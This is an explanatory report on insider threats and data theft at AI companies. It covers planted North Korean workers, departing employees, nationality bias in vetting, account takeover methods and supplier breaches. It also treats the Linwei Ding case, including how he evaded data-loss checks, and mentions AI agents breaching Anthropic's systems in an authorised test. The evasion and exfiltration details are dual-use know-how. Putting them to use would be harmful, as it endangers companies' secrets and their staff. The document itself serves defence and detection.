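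In June 2025 the Justice Department said that one group had used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies. Authorities had searched 29 suspected laptop farms in 16 states. The next month a court sentenced Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. Her scheme had reached 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million. In November 2025 the department announced five more guilty pleas in schemes that affected over 136 companies. These totals may count some companies more than once, and they exclude workers who haven't been caught.

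Most of these workers seem to want the salary rather than secrets, but they still get an employee's access. The FBI warned in *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025) that some had used it to copy their employers' code and then demanded money for it. In the June 2025 case, one conspirator reached restricted technical files at a California defence contractor that develops AI equipment.

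The FBI recommends checking identity at the interview, at the start of the job and again during employment, because the person who passes the interview may not be the one who does the work. It also advises recruiters to look for phone numbers, email addresses and passages of text that appear in more than one application. An interviewer can ask casual questions about the town where an applicant claims to live or study. Applicants may use software to change their faces on a video call, so the FBI advises companies to do as much of the hiring as possible in person.

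An AI company whose engineers work in an office has an advantage because it can require new employees to collect their laptops in person and show the same identity document they used when applying. Contractors are harder to verify, because a staffing agency may do the checks and the company may never meet the worker. The company should make the agency apply the same rules, and should test a sample of the results itself. It should also phone anyone who asks for a laptop to be sent to a different address from the one on their documents, although the person may just have moved.

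These checks only establish that people are who they claim to be. A planted employee who uses a real name, has a real degree and has never committed a crime will pass them all. It therefore makes sense to combine strict vetting with access controls and monitoring of insider risk, which Anthropic says it does, according to Constantin.

### Employees about to leave

An employee who takes files to a new job may have no outside recruiter. Often the employee first decides to leave and goes to a few interviews, then collects some work, perhaps because it would be useful in the new job or feels like personal property, and gives notice. Apple and xAI have both sued over material they allege former employees took.

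CERT, a security research programme at Carnegie Mellon University, has studied many insider cases. Andrew Moore, Dawn Cappelli and colleagues analysed 48 thefts in detail for *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (2011) and described two main kinds of thief. An "entitled independent" acts mostly alone and feels ownership of work they helped create. An "ambitious leader" recruits colleagues to get a more complete set of secrets, often to start a business or help another organisation. Most of the thieves had permission to open what they took.

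CERT found that such thefts cluster around departure, with most of the thieves taking at least some of the material within about a month of leaving. This finding is useful because every company records resignations and can review the people who are leaving. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees and 15% leave each year. Spending half a day on each of those 600 people would take 300 working days a year, or the time of about one and a half investigators. The company could afford that, but not a close review of all 4,000 employees every month.

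Still, the sample is only 48 cases, all at least 15 years old, and it includes only thefts that were discovered. Companies often examine an employee's computer after a resignation but rarely examine the computers of those who stay, so they would find more thefts near departures even if thefts were spread evenly over the years. A review of his last month at Google would have missed nearly all the copying by Linwei Ding, the convicted engineer. He had done most of it by the spring of 2023 and resigned at the end of that year.

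A review of what a departing employee copied should reach back further if the person had more sensitive access. Two months may be enough for a salesperson, while a year seems sensible for someone who knew a training method that rivals lack. Reviewers should look at which files the person copied as well as how many, since people who are leaving often save payslips, family photos and their own performance reviews. Copying a design document from a project the person left two years ago is harder to explain.

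When an employee gives notice, the company can remove access to the most sensitive compartments that day and leave the rest in place until the work is handed over. An exit interview gives the employee a chance to return devices and ask what they may keep. Some people take files because they believe the files are theirs, and a clear answer may be enough to stop them. California law voids most agreements not to join a competitor, so companies there can't prevent the employee from moving to one.

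A company that hires an engineer can be liable for files the engineer stole from a previous employer. It can tell recruits in writing to bring nothing from their old jobs, and its managers can avoid asking how a rival solved a particular problem. An AI company that takes these precautions carefully also has a stronger case when it complains about its own departing staff.

### Suspicion by nationality

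Vetting for foreign influence can easily become suspicion of foreigners. The main evidence is the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department started in 2018 to fight economic espionage and other threats from China. *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao, 2021) examined 77 of its cases and found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted.

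The conviction figure makes the programme look somewhat worse than it was, because many defendants were in China and never stood trial. But the small share of espionage charges is hard to excuse. Many cases involved academics accused of failing to disclose Chinese links on forms. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later.

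The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had seen no sign that prejudice drove its decisions. But he accepted that grouping the cases under that name had helped create a perception that the department used a lower standard for prosecuting people with ties to China.

The harm spread well beyond the defendants. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023) and found that 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. AI companies employ many researchers born in China. A company that treats having relatives there as evidence of disloyalty could lose some of these researchers to rivals. It would also receive fewer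 reports, because an engineer whose relatives are under pressure won't tell its security team.

A company can base its checks on access and conduct instead of nationality. Everyone who joins the most sensitive compartment gets the same vetting, wherever they were born. Everyone declares outside income and sponsored travel, and the company responds to any failure to declare them, whichever country the money came from. This is also more secure, because recruiters can get around a rule that singles out one nationality by approaching people of another.

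A rule about "foreign contacts" applies to everybody but mostly affects people with family abroad, so a company can use it to single out employees by nationality without mentioning nationality. Narrower wording helps. Employees shouldn't have to report calling a mother in Beijing, but they should have to report a stranger's request for a design document, even if the stranger lives in California. The company can also check each year whether it investigates one group disproportionately, and whether it finds wrongdoing as often in those cases as in others. If it finds wrongdoing much less often, investigators are probably opening cases against that group on weaker evidence.

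US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US as an export to that person's country, which may need a licence. The company's lawyers have to collect employees' nationalities to comply, but they don't have to share them with the people who decide whom to investigate.

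## Employee accounts taken over from outside

Vetting and good management can't stop an outsider who logs in as an honest employee. The outsider needs something the company's systems accept as proof of identity, such as a password, a session token, a new login issued by a careless help desk or a permission the employee once gave to another application. Each method leaves different traces in the logs, and a control that blocks one may not stop the others.

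### Stolen passwords

Thieves steal passwords through fake login pages and malware, or try a password that the employee reused and that leaked from another website. The company's log then records an ordinary successful login, usually from a device and network the employee has never used. Most companies also use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a six-digit code from the employee's phone. This works well against reused passwords, but a fake login page can collect the code too, and the thief can use it within seconds.

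A hardware-bound login key prevents a fake login site from capturing a login that works on the real one. The key is a small device, or a chip in the laptop, holding a secret number that never leaves it. At each login the website sends a random challenge, and the key signs it together with the website's address. If the employee is on a fake site, the signature is tied to the wrong address and the real site rejects it. The employee also has no code to type into the fake site by mistake.

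In the summer of 2022, attackers sent text messages linking to fake login pages to employees of many technology companies. Cloudflare, which provides network and security services, reported that three of its employees entered their passwords, but the attackers still couldn't log in because the company required hardware keys. Twilio, a communications company that faced a very similar attack, lost customer data. Two companies are a small sample, but hardware keys are designed to stop this kind of attack.

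### Stolen session tokens

After an employee logs in, the website gives the browser a session token, the piece of data that keeps the employee logged in. Anyone who copies it can act as the employee until it expires. The thief doesn't need the password or the hardware key, because the employee has already used them.

Many thieves get tokens through infostealers, malware that collects saved passwords and tokens from a browser. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) reports that the stolen data includes API keys, which programs use like passwords, and reusable session tokens for AI services. A stolen token for an employee's chatbot account could expose whatever the employee has pasted into the chatbot, which at an AI company may include research code.

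In these cases, one session may appear to come from two machines, with no new login in the log. A change of network address is weak evidence, since an employee's address also changes when they walk from the office to a café. A session that switches from a Mac to a Windows computer is much harder to explain.

Companies can limit the damage by making tokens expire sooner. A thief who steals a token at a random point in its life has, on average, half that life left to use it, which is 15 days for a 30-day token and 30 minutes for a one-hour token. But 30 minutes is still plenty of time to copy a customer list. Researchers at the security firm BeyondTrust found a token that expired quickly and looked for a way to use it before it expired, according to SecurityWeek.

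It is therefore better to tie the token to the device as well. The laptop keeps a secret key in a chip, and the website regularly requires proof that the key is still there, so a copied token soon stops working on any other machine. Google has developed a version of this for Chrome, called Device Bound Session Credentials. It doesn't help while malware is running on the employee's laptop, because the thief can then use the account from the laptop itself.

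### Deceiving the help desk

An outsider who can't steal a login may persuade the help desk to issue a new one. The caller claims to be an employee who has lost a phone, and asks for a password reset or to register a new device. The log then contains a reset, a newly registered device and a login from it. An employee who really has lost a phone produces the same records, so nobody can tell from the log alone whether the caller was the employee.

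In July 2025, the cleaning products company Clorox sued Cognizant, which ran its help desk. Clorox alleges that in August 2023 Cognizant's staff reset passwords and multi-factor logins for a caller without checking who it was, and that the resulting attack cost Clorox $380 million. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help desk services and that it had performed them reasonably, and blamed Clorox's own security.

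The usual defence is a call-back check, in which the help desk worker hangs up and phones the number the company already has for the employee. That number should have been on file for some time, since an outsider with partial access could have changed it recently. The worker shouldn't rely on recognising the employee's voice, because software can now imitate a voice from a short recording. For people in the most sensitive compartments, the company can require an in-person visit.

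Companies that use hardware keys especially need this check, because a thief who can't get past the key has a good reason to ask for a replacement. Companies also shouldn't judge help desk staff mainly on how quickly they close requests, since that encourages staff to skip the call.

### Permissions granted to connected applications

Employees often connect one application to another, for example to let an AI assistant read their calendar. The employee clicks "allow" once, and the assistant's maker receives a token that works without the password. Most services do this through a standard called OAuth. According to IT Brief Australia, such connections often remain long after setup, and central security teams may hardly know they exist. A thief who steals the token from the application's maker can use it without passing a multi-factor check.

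This happened in 2026 to Vercel, which hosts websites and AI applications. At least one Vercel employee had signed up for an AI office suite with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions, according to the *Security Update* (2026) from Context.ai, the start-up that made the suite. An intruder broke into Context.ai's cloud systems, probably took some users' tokens, and appears to have used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, which holds the company's email and documents. TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach*, citing the research firm Hudson Rock, links the original break-in to a Context.ai employee with sensitive access.

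Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over the employee's Google account, moved on to the employee's Vercel account, and decrypted some customers' "environment variables", which are settings that can include passwords and keys for other systems. The attacker got only variables that customers had not marked as sensitive, but Vercel still told customers to treat any keys among them as exposed. The security firm Wiz, in *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise*, calls the breach a double supply chain attack because the intruder went through Context.ai to reach Vercel and through Vercel to reach its customers.

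The Vercel employee did nothing dishonest, and may have clicked through a routine consent screen. Context.ai points out that Vercel's own settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access. Requiring an administrator to approve each new application would probably have prevented the attack on Vercel, but not the one on Context.ai.

A larger theft began with Salesloft, whose Drift chatbot answers visitors on company websites. Many firms had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens for these connections, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client note from the law firm McDermott. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's investigation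 of how the thieves used the tokens. They copied data from about August 8 to August 18, and Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

The thieves copied support cases, accounts, users and sales opportunities, according to ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025). They seem to have been looking mainly for passwords and keys to other systems. A competitor with the same tokens would have got the customer list and the sales pipeline. The first known copying came at least 39 days after the end of June, so tokens that expired after a month would have been useless by then unless the thieves kept renewing them.

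Cloudflare was among the victims, three years after its hardware keys stopped the fake login pages. The keys couldn't help because no person logs in when one piece of software connects to another. According to Salesforce Ben, a site for Salesforce users, the intruder spent several days exploring the system, paused, and returned on August 16 to check how much data there was. The next day the intruder switched to new infrastructure, copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, and tried to delete the export job. Cloudflare learned of the problem from Salesforce and Salesloft on August 23. It later searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had used them.

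The logs did contain clues, including the thieves' network addresses and program names, which Larsen and colleagues published. One program was called "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". An unfamiliar program name is a stronger warning sign on a chatbot's connection than on a person's, since software tends to do the same few things every day. A company can also accept connections only from the supplier's known addresses and limit how much data each application can export, since a chatbot that needs a few records per conversation doesn't need to export every support case.

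Suppliers' first notices may leave out the most important fact. Krebs on Security (2025) found that Salesloft, in its August 20 notice, asked customers to reconnect Drift but didn't mention the token theft. Google publicly described the theft on August 26, and two days later advised all Drift customers to treat every connected token as potentially compromised. Context.ai had dealt with its own intrusion a month before it learned, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken tokens. Canceling a supplier's tokens at the first report of trouble is therefore safer than waiting for confirmation.

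Before any such report, companies should regularly review their connected applications to find out who approved each one, what it can read and whether anybody still uses it. Trend Micro (2026) recommends treating these applications as outside suppliers and getting rid of long-lived secrets. Larsen advises companies that have had a theft to check their Salesforce logs for unusual queries and logins, and to search the records for passwords and keys that need replacing. Companies could also search them before a theft, since support staff and customers often paste keys into support cases.

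### Suppliers that hold the data

A thief may not need to enter the AI company's systems if a supplier has a copy of the data. In November 2025, attackers used fraudulent text messages to deceive employees at Mixpanel, which analysed web traffic for OpenAI. They exported data about users of OpenAI's API, including names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser details, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach*. OpenAI said the attackers got no chats, passwords, API keys or payment details. CyberInsider reports that OpenAI then stopped using Mixpanel.

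Those names and addresses are part of a customer list, though without prices or contract dates. The export happened on Mixpanel's systems, so OpenAI couldn't have caught it by watching its own logs. A company can require suppliers to report break-ins quickly and share their logs, but sending them less data is more reliable. Mixpanel could presumably have counted visits using random identifiers instead of names.

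Suppliers of AI services may hold more valuable material. Fireworks, which provides AI systems to more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October 2026, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). In the first, a criminal group took billing information and secrets that give access to other systems. In the second, attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines and used it to reach invoices, payment history and datasets. The breaches also affected some customers of Notion, which makes workplace software, who may never have heard of Fireworks or its cloud provider.

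The same month, the security start-up Cathedral tested Anthropic under a programme that lets outside researchers look for weaknesses and report them. Its AI agents got into Anthropic's internal systems through other companies' software in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). They reached meeting transcripts, salary details and Slack messages about advanced models. Nobody has named the software or the weaknesses, so it is unclear whether the agents used an employee's login.

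Anthropic confirms that Cathedral reached a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems, but not customer conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic told the *Washington Post* that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). The systems contained some business contacts for customers and partners, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same reporting. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it minimized its access to data.

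In both accounts, Cathedral got in through ordinary business tools. According to Anthropic, it had first spent days attacking the company's own software without success. Strong protection for model weights doesn't cover a sales tool. The Slack messages matter because employees discuss designs in chat that they would never leave in an open folder.

In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took design details from staff discussions, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but didn't tell the public (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*). The public accounts don't explain how the hacker got in, so it's unclear whether this was an account takeover.

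### Telling a takeover from a dishonest employee

When an outsider takes over an account, the device, network and working hours often change, while the job role attached to the account stays the same. The real employee usually keeps working, so the log may contain two streams of activity under one name. The outsider also has to find out where things are, as the intruder at Cloudflare did for several days. A dishonest employee already knows where things are and normally uses the same laptop in the same office at the usual hours, but starts opening files on different subjects, which may have little to do with their current work.

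Typing rhythm can help too, because people differ in how long they hold each key and pause between keys. Kevin Killourhy and Roy Maxion tested this in *Comparing Anomaly-Detection Algorithms for Keystroke Dynamics* (2009), in which 51 people typed the same password 400 times each. The best of 14 methods missed about 10% of impostors when set to reject the real typist at the same rate. That error rate is too high to justify accusing anyone, and a new keyboard or a sore wrist could raise it. Typing rhythm also can't reveal the use of a stolen application token, since nobody types anything.

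These signs can mislead. If an outsider controls the employee's own laptop through malware, the activity still comes from the usual device and network. If an employee sells a password, the buyer's logins look the same as a thief's. Location records can also be false. Prosecutors said that a colleague scanned Linwei Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China.

Consider an invented engineer who prepares training data in San Francisco. All times in the log are San Francisco time.

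| Time | Log entry |
| --- | --- |
| Friday 17:50 | Last activity on the engineer's usual laptop, in the office |
| Monday 16:15 | Help desk registers a replacement laptop and login key after a phone call |
| Tuesday 02:40 | First login from the replacement laptop, on a hotel network in Singapore |
| Tuesday 02:50 to 04:30 | Account opens 45 documents about training data |
| Tuesday 04:35 | Account opens 12 documents about chip design, a subject new to this engineer |

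Access that looks like an engineer's normal work could easily be a takeover. An outsider may have phoned the help desk, registered a laptop and logged in while the engineer was asleep, then read what the engineer normally reads before looking for something more valuable.

The engineer could also be the thief, and may be in Singapore to meet a competitor. In that case, the old laptop may really have broken, and only the last entry is suspicious.

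There may also be an innocent explanation. The engineer may have flown to a conference in Singapore over the weekend, and 02:40 in San Francisco is early evening there. The laptop may have failed, and a colleague on the chip team may have asked how quickly the training data needs to load.

The security team should first phone the engineer on a number that was on file before Monday. If the engineer is at home and never asked for a laptop, the team should cut off the account and cancel the new key immediately. If the engineer is in Singapore, the team can check that the replacement laptop's serial number matches one the company issued. A travel booking alone isn't enough, because an outsider who has read the engineer's calendar could have waited for the trip.

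A genuine trip and laptop explain the first four entries but not the chip documents. The engineer's manager may know why the engineer needed them. If not, 12 documents are still very weak evidence of theft, and the team would need to compare them with what the engineer and similar colleagues read over a longer period.

Cutting off the account is the right response to a takeover, but it would warn a dishonest employee to destroy evidence. When the team can't tell which it is dealing with, it can end all of the account's sessions and require a new login with the hardware key. An outsider with only a stolen session token can't get back in, while the employee, honest or not, can log in again and probably won't get suspicious. In the Singapore case, the team would have to require a key registered before Monday or a visit to the local office, because an outsider who had deceived the help desk would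 have the new key.

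## Copying small amounts over a long time

When an employee steals data at their usual desk, on their own laptop, the security team won't see a new device or a strange location. If the employee also copies only a little at a time, the usual software for stopping leaks probably won't catch the theft either.

### Why rules about single transfers fail

Companies commonly use data-loss prevention software, which checks files leaving a laptop, a mail server or the company network against rules on things such as size, content and destination. One rule might raise an alert when someone sends out more than 500 MB in a day. Others might block certain file types or uploads to unapproved websites. These rules are good at stopping accidents, such as a salesperson attaching the whole customer list to the wrong email, and they also catch thieves who are in a hurry.

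But the software applies each rule to one transfer, or one day's transfers, without counting earlier ones. Employees often have a good reason to send a single document outside the company, so the rules have to allow it. A rule that allows one such transfer also allows 300 of them if they are spread out over time.

Stricter rules produce more false alarms. Suppose 4,000 employees each send ten files outside their company every working day. If a rule flags 1% of those 40,000 files, the security team gets 400 alerts a day. At five minutes each, checking them takes about 33 hours, a full day's work for four analysts. An analyst who reached the thief's upload would probably close the alert, because one short PDF is rarely suspicious by itself.

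Stealing slowly has disadvantages for the thief. The material can go out of date while the thief is still collecting it, and colleagues have more time to notice something. Small amounts also add up, so slow theft is harder to hide when someone tracks the total.

### How Linwei Ding copied Google's files

The best-documented slow theft from an AI company is Linwei Ding's theft from Google. Google hired him in 2019 to develop software for running graphics processing units (GPUs) efficiently. GPUs are chips widely used to train AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job gave him authorised access to confidential information about Google's supercomputing data centres. He began uploading it to a personal Google Cloud account on May 21, 2022, and continued at intervals until May 2, 2023.

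Ding copied the contents of the files into Apple Notes on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded the PDFs from Google's network. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection but didn't explain exactly how. It may have helped because a new PDF doesn't keep the original's file name or type, so a detection rule that relies on them no longer works. Google's staff presumably also use Google's cloud services for their work, so the destination may have looked ordinary unless the monitoring software could tell a personal account from a company one. A company can partly address this by recording when someone copies a lot of text out of a restricted document, whatever happens to the text afterwards.

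Google logged transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, and both software and human analysts regularly reviewed the records for signs of malicious activity. One alert went off if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another. Google therefore had evidence of Ding's uploads from the start, but nobody recognised them as theft.

The indictment divides the stolen secrets into seven categories. Three concern Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips: the internal specifications of the chip's main components, the design and performance of whole TPU systems, and the software that manages large groups of TPUs. Two cover Google's GPU machines and the software that connects them. The last two cover a chip component and software for the SmartNIC, Google's custom network card, which moves data quickly between machines.

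Together, these documents describe how to make thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Ding worked mainly on GPU software, so the detailed TPU specifications were probably the furthest from his daily work. That mismatch might have been a better clue than the size of any upload.

### His work for two Chinese companies

In June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, the chief executive of a start-up called Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology sent Ding several emails. They indicated that the company had offered him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and joined meetings there to raise money for Rongshu. In April, its chief executive told potential investors that Ding held the post.

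By the end of May 2023, Ding had also founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and was its chief executive. Zhisuan planned to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. Ding got it into MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme for start-ups, and gave an affiliate of the programme a 7% stake in return for investment. A document he sent to a Zhisuan chat group mentioned the team's experience with Google's computing platform, followed by the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

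He didn't tell Google about either company. At the trial, prosecutors argued that the copying tracked his business activities, and that he uploaded more documents when potential investors asked for more technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Google couldn't have made this connection at the time, because it had no way of knowing what investors were asking. It might have found the companies themselves by searching business registers and start-up programmes for the names of employees with the most sensitive access. Such a search takes little effort, although common names would produce many false matches.

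### How Google noticed

On December 2, 2023, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China, and this time Google detected the upload. The indictment doesn't explain how. Google automatically restricts network access for employees who travel to China, so his location may have drawn attention to the upload.

On December 8, Ding told a Google investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work and had no intention of leaving. He also signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all non-public information from his job. His explanation was believable for a single upload, and Google seems to have accepted it for the time being. It would not have explained the more than 1,000 files he had uploaded earlier, which he didn't mention.

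He still had those files. According to the US Department of Justice, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He sent his resignation on December 26, so he downloaded them after signing the statement.

Around December 29, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing five weeks earlier. It suspended his network access, remotely locked his laptop and searched his past activity, where it found the year of uploads. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

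Google uncovered the main theft through news of a conference, about 19 months after the first upload. If it had searched Ding's history as soon as it detected the December upload, it would probably have found the rest three weeks sooner, before he copied the documents to his own computer. Any company that catches a suspicious transfer should review that person's earlier transfers before accepting an explanation.

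The search worked only because Google still had the records. If Google had deleted its transfer logs after 90 days, the December 29 search would have reached back only to September 30. It would have found the December upload but nothing from the main period of copying, which ended in May. Finding the first upload required logs going back at least 587 days.

### The verdict and the sentence

On January 29, 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category. The jury took three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), and rejected his lawyers' argument that the documents weren't trade secrets.

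On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven of Ding's convictions for economic espionage because prosecutors hadn't proved that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit China's government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). The seven theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

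On September 1, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a fine of $2,500 and nearly $190,000 in restitution, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports about the same restitution but a fine of $25,000. In October, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four investment entities, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026).

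In his August ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If a disorganised thief could copy files for nearly a year at a company with Google's resources, a careful one could probably do the same at other companies.

### How small the daily amounts were

The official count of more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets is one of several counts, which differ partly because they measure different things. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) mentioned more than 500 confidential files, and the 2025 version mentioned more than 1,000. According to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*, the government later put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. The case focused on 105 documents that prosecutors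 said contained trade secrets, and the official count of 2,000 pages is probably the length of those documents. The growing file count suggests that an early estimate of a slow theft may be much too low.

If each page were a 100 KB PDF, 2,000 pages would total 200 MB, or about 0.6 MB a day over the 346 days between the first and last uploads of the main period. An alert set at 500 MB a day would never have gone off. Even the full 14,000 pages would average only 4 MB a day.

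Ding didn't upload files every day, so he must have uploaded more than these averages on some days. But he could have sent all 2,000 pages in one day without reaching 500 MB, and all 14,000 in three. A thief who wants documents therefore doesn't need to copy them slowly to get past a size limit like this one. Copying slowly matters more when somebody looks at the number of documents. Almost any reviewer would question an employee who uploaded 1,255 documents in a day, while fewer than four a day could easily pass for work.

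### Other routes and the records they leave

Personal cloud storage is one of several ways to take information out in small amounts. This table lists the main ones, with the records a well-equipped company could have of each.

| Route | What the company's records can show | When they show nothing about the copying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal cloud storage | Time, size, file name and destination of each upload | The upload comes from a personal device on another network |
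| Messages | Full text of work email and chat, but often only the use of a private messaging app | The employee types the message on a personal phone |
| Photographs of a screen | Who opened the document and when | Nearly always, unless a security camera covers the desk |
| Memory and speech | Who opened the document or attended the meeting | Always, unless the conversation takes place on a recorded line |
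| Outside AI assistants | Visits to the website, and the pasted text if software on the laptop records it | The employee types the information into a personal device |

Logs of cloud storage use need to include the account as well as the web address, since a company and its employees may use the same service. The storage provider has records too, but the employer usually can't demand them. In Ding's case, the FBI needed a search warrant to get the contents of his two accounts.

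Private messages are harder for an employer to find. Even when an employee uses a messaging app on a company laptop, encryption may prevent the company from reading the messages on its network. The phones at both ends usually keep copies, which investigators may be able to recover if they can seize a phone, but they need a suspect first.

Photographing a screen moves no files, so data-loss prevention software has nothing to check. Colleagues may be the best defence. In a 2019 criminal complaint, the FBI said an Apple employee had reported seeing an engineer, Jizhong Chen, taking photographs in the workspace of the company's self-driving car project. According to the complaint, Apple investigated and found that he had thousands of its files on a personal computer. Chen pleaded not guilty. Photographs have also become more useful to thieves, because an ordinary phone can now turn a picture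 of a page into searchable text within seconds.

Information an employee memorises leaves no trace until somebody uses it. An engineer can't memorise 14,000 pages but can easily remember which of three training methods failed. In *Al Minor & Associates v. Martin* (2008), the Ohio Supreme Court ruled that a client list can be a trade secret even if a former employee knows it only from memory. The employer still has to prove what the person remembered, usually by inferring it from what a competitor did next.

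### Pasting into AI assistants

Employees often paste company information into outside AI assistants, mostly to work faster. Nicole Gillespie, Steven Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Almost half of the employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, such as putting sensitive company information into free public tools. People may be reluctant to admit this, so the true share could be higher.

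The employer often can't read these conversations. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 15% of employees regularly used generative AI services on their work devices, and that 72% of those users had signed up with a personal email address. A company that buys its own accounts can usually keep and search what employees type. With a personal account, the company may know only that someone visited the website, and the employee can open the same conversation at home. Verizon's figures cover only the accounts, so they don't measure how much confidential material leaves this way.

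Monitoring can catch some uploads of sensitive documents to public chatbots. Politico reported in January 2026 that Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, had uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT in summer 2025. The uploads set off several automated warnings. The agency said that he had permission to use ChatGPT and that his use was short-term and limited. Gottumukkala wasn't accused of stealing anything, and most alerts of this kind will probably involve people who aren't stealing either, so a company shouldn't treat an upload by itself as evidence of espionage.

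The assistant's provider may have a full copy of the conversation, but perhaps not for long. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered it to keep chat records it would otherwise have deleted, because the *New York Times* and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI's duty to keep new records ended that September. A company that suspects an employee of using this route should therefore have its lawyers send the provider a preservation request quickly.

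This route particularly concerns AI companies because the outside assistant may belong to a direct competitor. An engineer who pastes training code into a rival's chatbot has sent it to the rival's servers, even if the rival's terms and privacy settings prevent its staff from reading it. Giving employees a good internal assistant can reduce the temptation and leave them less excuse for pasting restricted code into a competitor's product.

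None of this helps when an employee photographs a document or describes it in conversation, because the company's only record may be that the employee opened it. Companies should therefore log access to their most sensitive documents as carefully as they log transfers out of the network, recording who opened each document, when, from which device and for which project.

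## Building a picture of normal access

If 4,000 employees each open 200 documents in a working day, the access log grows by 800,000 lines, nearly all of them from honest work. Nobody can read that much. To detect slow theft, a company first has to describe ordinary access in enough detail that even small thefts stand out.

### Which records to keep, and for how long

The company needs to log each login, with its device and network, and every document that someone opens or previews. Previews matter because a person can photograph a page in a preview window without opening the file. Records of downloads, printing and sharing help investigators trace copies, and badge entries help them check whether the person was in the building. Search logs can show what someone was looking for even if they never found it, and Rippling's case against an alleged informant for Deel relies partly on such logs.

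These records usually come from separate systems, so the company also has to link them. Otherwise one employee's badge number, email address and chat name look like three people. Each document should have a project label. Without one, software can count the documents an engineer reads but can't easily determine whether they relate to the engineer's job.

Many companies delete these records too soon. The standard audit service for Microsoft's office software keeps them for 180 days, and the default was 90 days until October 2023, according to the technology site Petri. The premium service keeps file, email and login records for a year and most others for 180 days, and customers can extend this to ten years.

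In Linwei Ding's case, 180 days of records would have missed all of the main copying, and a year of records would have covered only the last four months of it. Two years would have covered all of it, so two years seems a sensible minimum for sensitive documents.

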